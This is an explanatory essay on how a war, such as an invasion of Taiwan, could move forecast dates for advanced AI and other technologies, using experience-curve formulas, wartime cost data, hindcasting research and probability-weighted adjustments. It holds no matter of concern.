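The sooner a forecaster expects advanced AI, the less time there is for a war to start first. The table shows the chance of war within a given period at two constant rates. One spreads Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40% chance of severe war evenly over 20 years, and the other spreads Manifold's 32% chance of invasion evenly from May 2026 to the end of 2029.

| Years until advanced AI | Chance of severe war first, 2023 estimate | Chance of invasion of Taiwan first, 2026 market rate |
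|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 12% | 41% |
| 10 | 23% | 65% |

The market's rate probably should not be extended to ten years, because many of the arguments for an invasion are mainly about the next few years. The risk could also depend on AI itself, since rapid progress might frighten a rival government into attacking sooner.

A war shortly before advanced AI arrives might also delay it less, because companies would already own most of the chips they needed, and the chips outside the war zone would keep running. A war several years earlier could interrupt the construction of the data centres and factories that later progress depends on.

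When a forecast is about a fixed date, the time left to recover from a war also matters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave AGI a 90% chance of avoiding derailment by war before 2100, compared with 70% before 2043, even though the longer period leaves more time for a war to happen. They reasoned that AGI could lose decades to a war and still arrive before 2100. A two-year delay hardly affects the odds for 2043 if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030, but it would make AGI miss that date if it would otherwise arrive in 2042.

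## Calculating how far a surge in demand moves a technology's date

AI forecasters have mostly guessed how many years a war might delay or speed up a technology. For a product already being manufactured, cost records from the Second World War allow a rough estimate of how much sooner extra orders would bring its price down to a given level. This method cannot predict when something will be invented, so the effect of research funding has to be estimated separately.

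### From extra orders to months gained

The starting point is Wright's law with a time trend:

c = c0 · Z^(−b) · e^(−at)

In normal times cumulative production, Z, grows at a steady rate g each month, and the logarithm of cost falls by a + bg. Suppose a surge of orders leaves cumulative production k times as high as it would otherwise have been. The logarithm of cost is then lower by an extra b · ln(k). Dividing this by the normal monthly fall gives the time gained:

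months gained = b · ln(k) / (a + bg) = s · ln(k) / g, where s = bg / (a + bg)

The term ln(k)/g is the time the industry would normally have taken to multiply its cumulative production by k, and s is the share of the normal fall in cost that comes from production experience rather than the passage of time.

For American contract prices during the war, Lafond and colleagues estimated b at 0.106 and a at 0.004, while cumulative production grew by about 0.035 a month. These figures put s at 0.48. A fourfold surge therefore gains

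0.48 × ln(4) / 0.035 ≈ 19 months

Crediting the whole fall in cost to experience would set s at 1 and give about 40 months, twice as much.

At this growth rate, quadrupling cumulative production requires extra orders equal to about seven years of output at the current monthly rate. Doubling output for a single year multiplies cumulative production by only 1.34 (k = 1.34) and brings the technology's date forward by about four months.

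The 19-month estimate is also very uncertain. The standard error of b is 0.045, and with only seven price series its 95% range runs from about zero to 0.22. A larger b goes with a smaller a, since the two have to add up to the same average fall in price. The gain from a fourfold surge could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 39 months.

The result also depends on g. The example uses the wartime growth rate of 3.5% a month as the normal rate, but few industries grow that fast in peacetime. At 1% a month, the same surge brings the date forward by 29 months. Without the time trend, the answer would be 139 months, so leaving the trend out causes the largest errors in slow-growing industries.

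A surge saves less time when a product is already improving quickly. In the wartime labour records, b was twice its value for contract prices, but the hours needed per unit were already falling by 6.6% a month. A fourfold surge in demand would therefore save less than five months.

### How the gain fades

Once the surge ends, monthly output may return to its old path. The extra units still count as experience, but they become a shrinking share of all units produced. The table continues the contract-price example.

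| Years after the surge | Cumulative production, relative to no surge | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 times | 19 |
| 1 | 3.0 times | 15 |
| 2 | 2.3 times | 11 |
| 3 | 1.9 times | 8 |
| 5 | 1.4 times | 4 |
| 10 | 1.04 times | Less than 1 |

A product that needs only the price reached at the end of the surge still arrives 19 months early, but one that needs a much lower price, reached five years later, arrives only four months early. The gain disappears faster if output drops below its pre-surge trend, as it may when buyers have stockpiled or a military customer leaves.

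Lower prices may attract new buyers, which would make the gain fade more slowly. With b at 0.106, however, the gain would last indefinitely only if each 1% cut in price raised sales by more than 9%. According to Our World in Data, prices fell more slowly again after the war, when demand shrank. That fits the model, but the cost records in the study the site summarises end in 1945, so they contain almost no evidence about peacetime.

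### Testing experience-curve forecasts

The formula shifts an existing forecast date, so the original forecast also needs to be reasonably good. Researchers test such forecasts by hindcasting, which means fitting a forecasting formula to the data available by a past year and comparing its predictions with what happened next.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year whatever the volume, did almost as well. The two were hard to tell apart because production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case.

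One of the six laws, like the formula above, combined cumulative production with a time trend. It fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent errors when predicting new data, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. A forecaster can avoid this problem by taking the original date from one of the simpler laws and using the combined formula only to estimate the shift, with values from an unusual period such as the war.

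Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They tested their answer on 51 products, using only six years of data for each forecast and looking up to 20 years ahead. In simplified form, it is

variance of the error in log cost ≈ 1.37 · σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes in the data, and σ measures how far cost typically strays from the experience curve in a year. The τ term comes from future surprises, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated past rate of improvement, so it shrinks as the record gets longer. The 1.37 allows for one year's surprise carrying over partly into the next.

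*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports roughly 6,000 test forecasts, whose actual errors were about as large as the theory predicted.

### From an error in cost to a range of dates

To turn these errors into dates, a forecaster can plot the expected cost over time, add lines one standard error above and below it, and note when each line reaches the target cost. The table shows the resulting dates for a target that the central forecast reaches in ten years, using the values that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues published. Each range covers roughly the middle two thirds of outcomes.

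| Product | Typical fall in cost per year | Range for a target expected in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 8 to 12 years |
| DRAM memory chips | 35% | 7 to 15 years |
| Titanium sponge | 9% | 7 to 15 years |
| Solar modules | 11% | 6 to 17 years |

A surge in demand that brings a technology forward by 19 months shifts the whole range of forecast dates earlier but doesn't narrow it. For solar modules, the expected date would move from ten years away to a little over eight, and the range would still be about eleven years wide. A shift of that size could matter a great deal to buyers and still be impossible to detect in the history of a single product.

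These ranges are too narrow for real forecasts, because the tests assumed that future production was known, and forecasters often get it wrong. According to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025), learning rates for solar power and batteries have stayed fairly stable, but forecasters have tended to assume too few doublings of production. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, whereas costs fell by 15% a year.

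Asking experts does not solve the problem. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found that models had predicted 2019 energy costs better than experts had, but that every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. They thought the likely reason was that policy, social pressure and markets had changed the whole energy sector. A wartime surge in orders could lead forecasters to underestimate progress in the same way.

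### Research funding

Production cannot lower the cost of something nobody has made yet, and even for existing products it is a poor substitute for research. Jamasb (2007) studied energy technologies at different stages of development and found no stage at which production lowered costs more than research did. For most of the technologies, extra production could do little to replace research, and extra research could do little to replace production.

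Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the speed of research. The best people and ideas tend to get money first, new recruits need training and supervision, and separate teams may repeat each other's work. A common model multiplies the speed of research by n^λ when the number of researchers grows by a factor of n, with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research.

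Some steps also have to wait for others. However many chemists worked on malaria during the war, each promising drug had to go through animal tests before anyone gave it to people. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on steps that extra staff cannot shorten, its new length is

new length = old length × (f + (1 − f) / n^λ)

This example assumes a ten-year project with f = 0.4 and λ = 0.5. These values are illustrative, since both vary by field.

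| Increase in researchers | Length of project | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | – |
| 4 times | 7 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 5.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 100 times | 4.6 years | 5.4 years |

Going from ten times as many researchers to a hundred times saves only another 16 months, and no number of researchers could finish in less than four years.

Money can sometimes shorten the wait by letting researchers try several methods at once instead of one after another, as in the atomic programme. This helps when the possible methods are already known, but does little when they all depend on the same missing idea.

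The example also assumes that the extra researchers were not already working on the problem, or on work that it depended on. If a war moves physicists from one part of a project to another, n rises for the second part and falls for the first.

### Four checks before changing a forecast

Before changing a technology's projected date, a forecaster should check what stage the technology has reached, what is holding it back now, how large the new demand is compared with existing demand, and how badly a war could damage its supply.

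The cost formula works only for an industry with a record of production. It would have been useless for radar in 1939, when nobody could say how fast production would have grown in peacetime. For new technologies, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes an alternative in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer. Researchers then use the experience of similar technologies to estimate how quickly costs will fall. When they tested this on solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs.

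The value of b can also change as a technology matures. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared the earliest phase of growth with the acceleration that followed. Costs fell more per doubling in the later phase in 35 of 49 cases, but they fell more per year in only 25 of 51. Many products, including bicycles and fridges, have no reliable experience curve, and extra orders for them would gain little or nothing.

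Extra orders bring a technology's date forward only if producers can fill them. Gambhir (2021) warns that shortages of materials and physical limits on performance can stop costs from falling as they did before. An order that depends on a new chip factory adds nothing to cumulative production for almost two years. If the constraint is electricity or trained staff, buying more chips will mostly raise chip prices.

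The effect of new demand depends on its size relative to what the industry already makes. Suppose a defence ministry's orders raised total purchases of AI chips by 12% for a year in which cumulative production would have doubled anyway. Then k is only 1.06, and the gain is about one month even if experience explains the entire fall in cost.

Some of a military order may not count as experience for civilian products. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which examines equipment for making hydrogen from water, points out that forecasters often do not know whether experience with one variant of a technology carries over to others, or whether learning is local or worldwide. If civilian manufacturers learned from only half the extra units in the fourfold surge, k would fall from 4 to 2.5 and the gain from 19 months to about 13.

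The formula also ignores damage and lost trade. With the contract-price figures, a complete halt in production for a year delays later cost targets by about six months, because the time trend continues to lower costs even though no production experience is gained. But customers cannot buy the product during that year, and the delay will be longer if factories or skilled workers are lost. A technology that depends on a few factories in a likely war zone could easily lose more time than military orders would save.

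### Adding the chance of war to a forecast

A forecaster who is unsure whether a war will happen can combine the possible outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 15% chance of a war early enough to affect a technology. Such a war has a 70% chance of delaying the technology by three years and a 30% chance of bringing it forward by one.

| Outcome | Probability | Change in date | Contribution to the average |
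|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 85% | None | 0 |
| War that delays | 10.5% | 36 months later | +3.8 months |
| War that speeds up | 4.5% | 12 months earlier | −0.5 months |
| Total | 100% | | +3.2 months |

Including the possibility of war moves the average date by only about three months, but it has a much larger effect on the risk of a long delay. If the original forecast was a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, the chance that the technology arrives more than four years late rises from 2.3% to 5.2%. The chance that it arrives more than four years early stays at about 2%.

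With these delays and gains, war would leave the average date unchanged only if three quarters of wars sped up the technology. The average shift is also proportional to the chance of war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of severe war at 40%, which would make the average delay nearly nine months.

### Counting the same war twice

A forecast based on past trends may already include the effects of war. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts for 53 technologies, some of which had abrupt changes in trend. They did not model those breaks separately, but the breaks still increased the measured errors. A forecaster who takes an error range from such data and then widens it for every possible disruption will make the range too wide.

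From 1962 to 1968, integrated circuits became about 40% cheaper each year while the US government bought much of the output. A forecaster who extended that trend to estimate the average date, then moved the date earlier for expected military orders, would count the effect of similar orders twice.

One remedy is to adjust only for the difference between the past and the expected future. If wars like the one in the example affected 10% of comparable periods in the historical data, and the forecaster expects a 15% chance of another, only the extra five percentage points call for an adjustment. This makes the average delay about one month instead of three. The forecast still needs the full adjustment if the trend was measured entirely in peaceful decades, or if the possible war is much larger than any in the data.

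The wartime estimates of a and b probably already include some effects of research. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of chemical manufacturing in which costs followed production most closely for products whose makers had also run research projects on the manufacturing process. Adding a separate gain for research to the 19 months could therefore count part of that gain twice.

Expert forecasts are harder to correct because experts seldom state what they assumed about war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a separate figure for war, so a reader who disagrees with it can replace it. A reader cannot do the same with a single median date from a survey unless the survey also asked respondents whether they had allowed for war.
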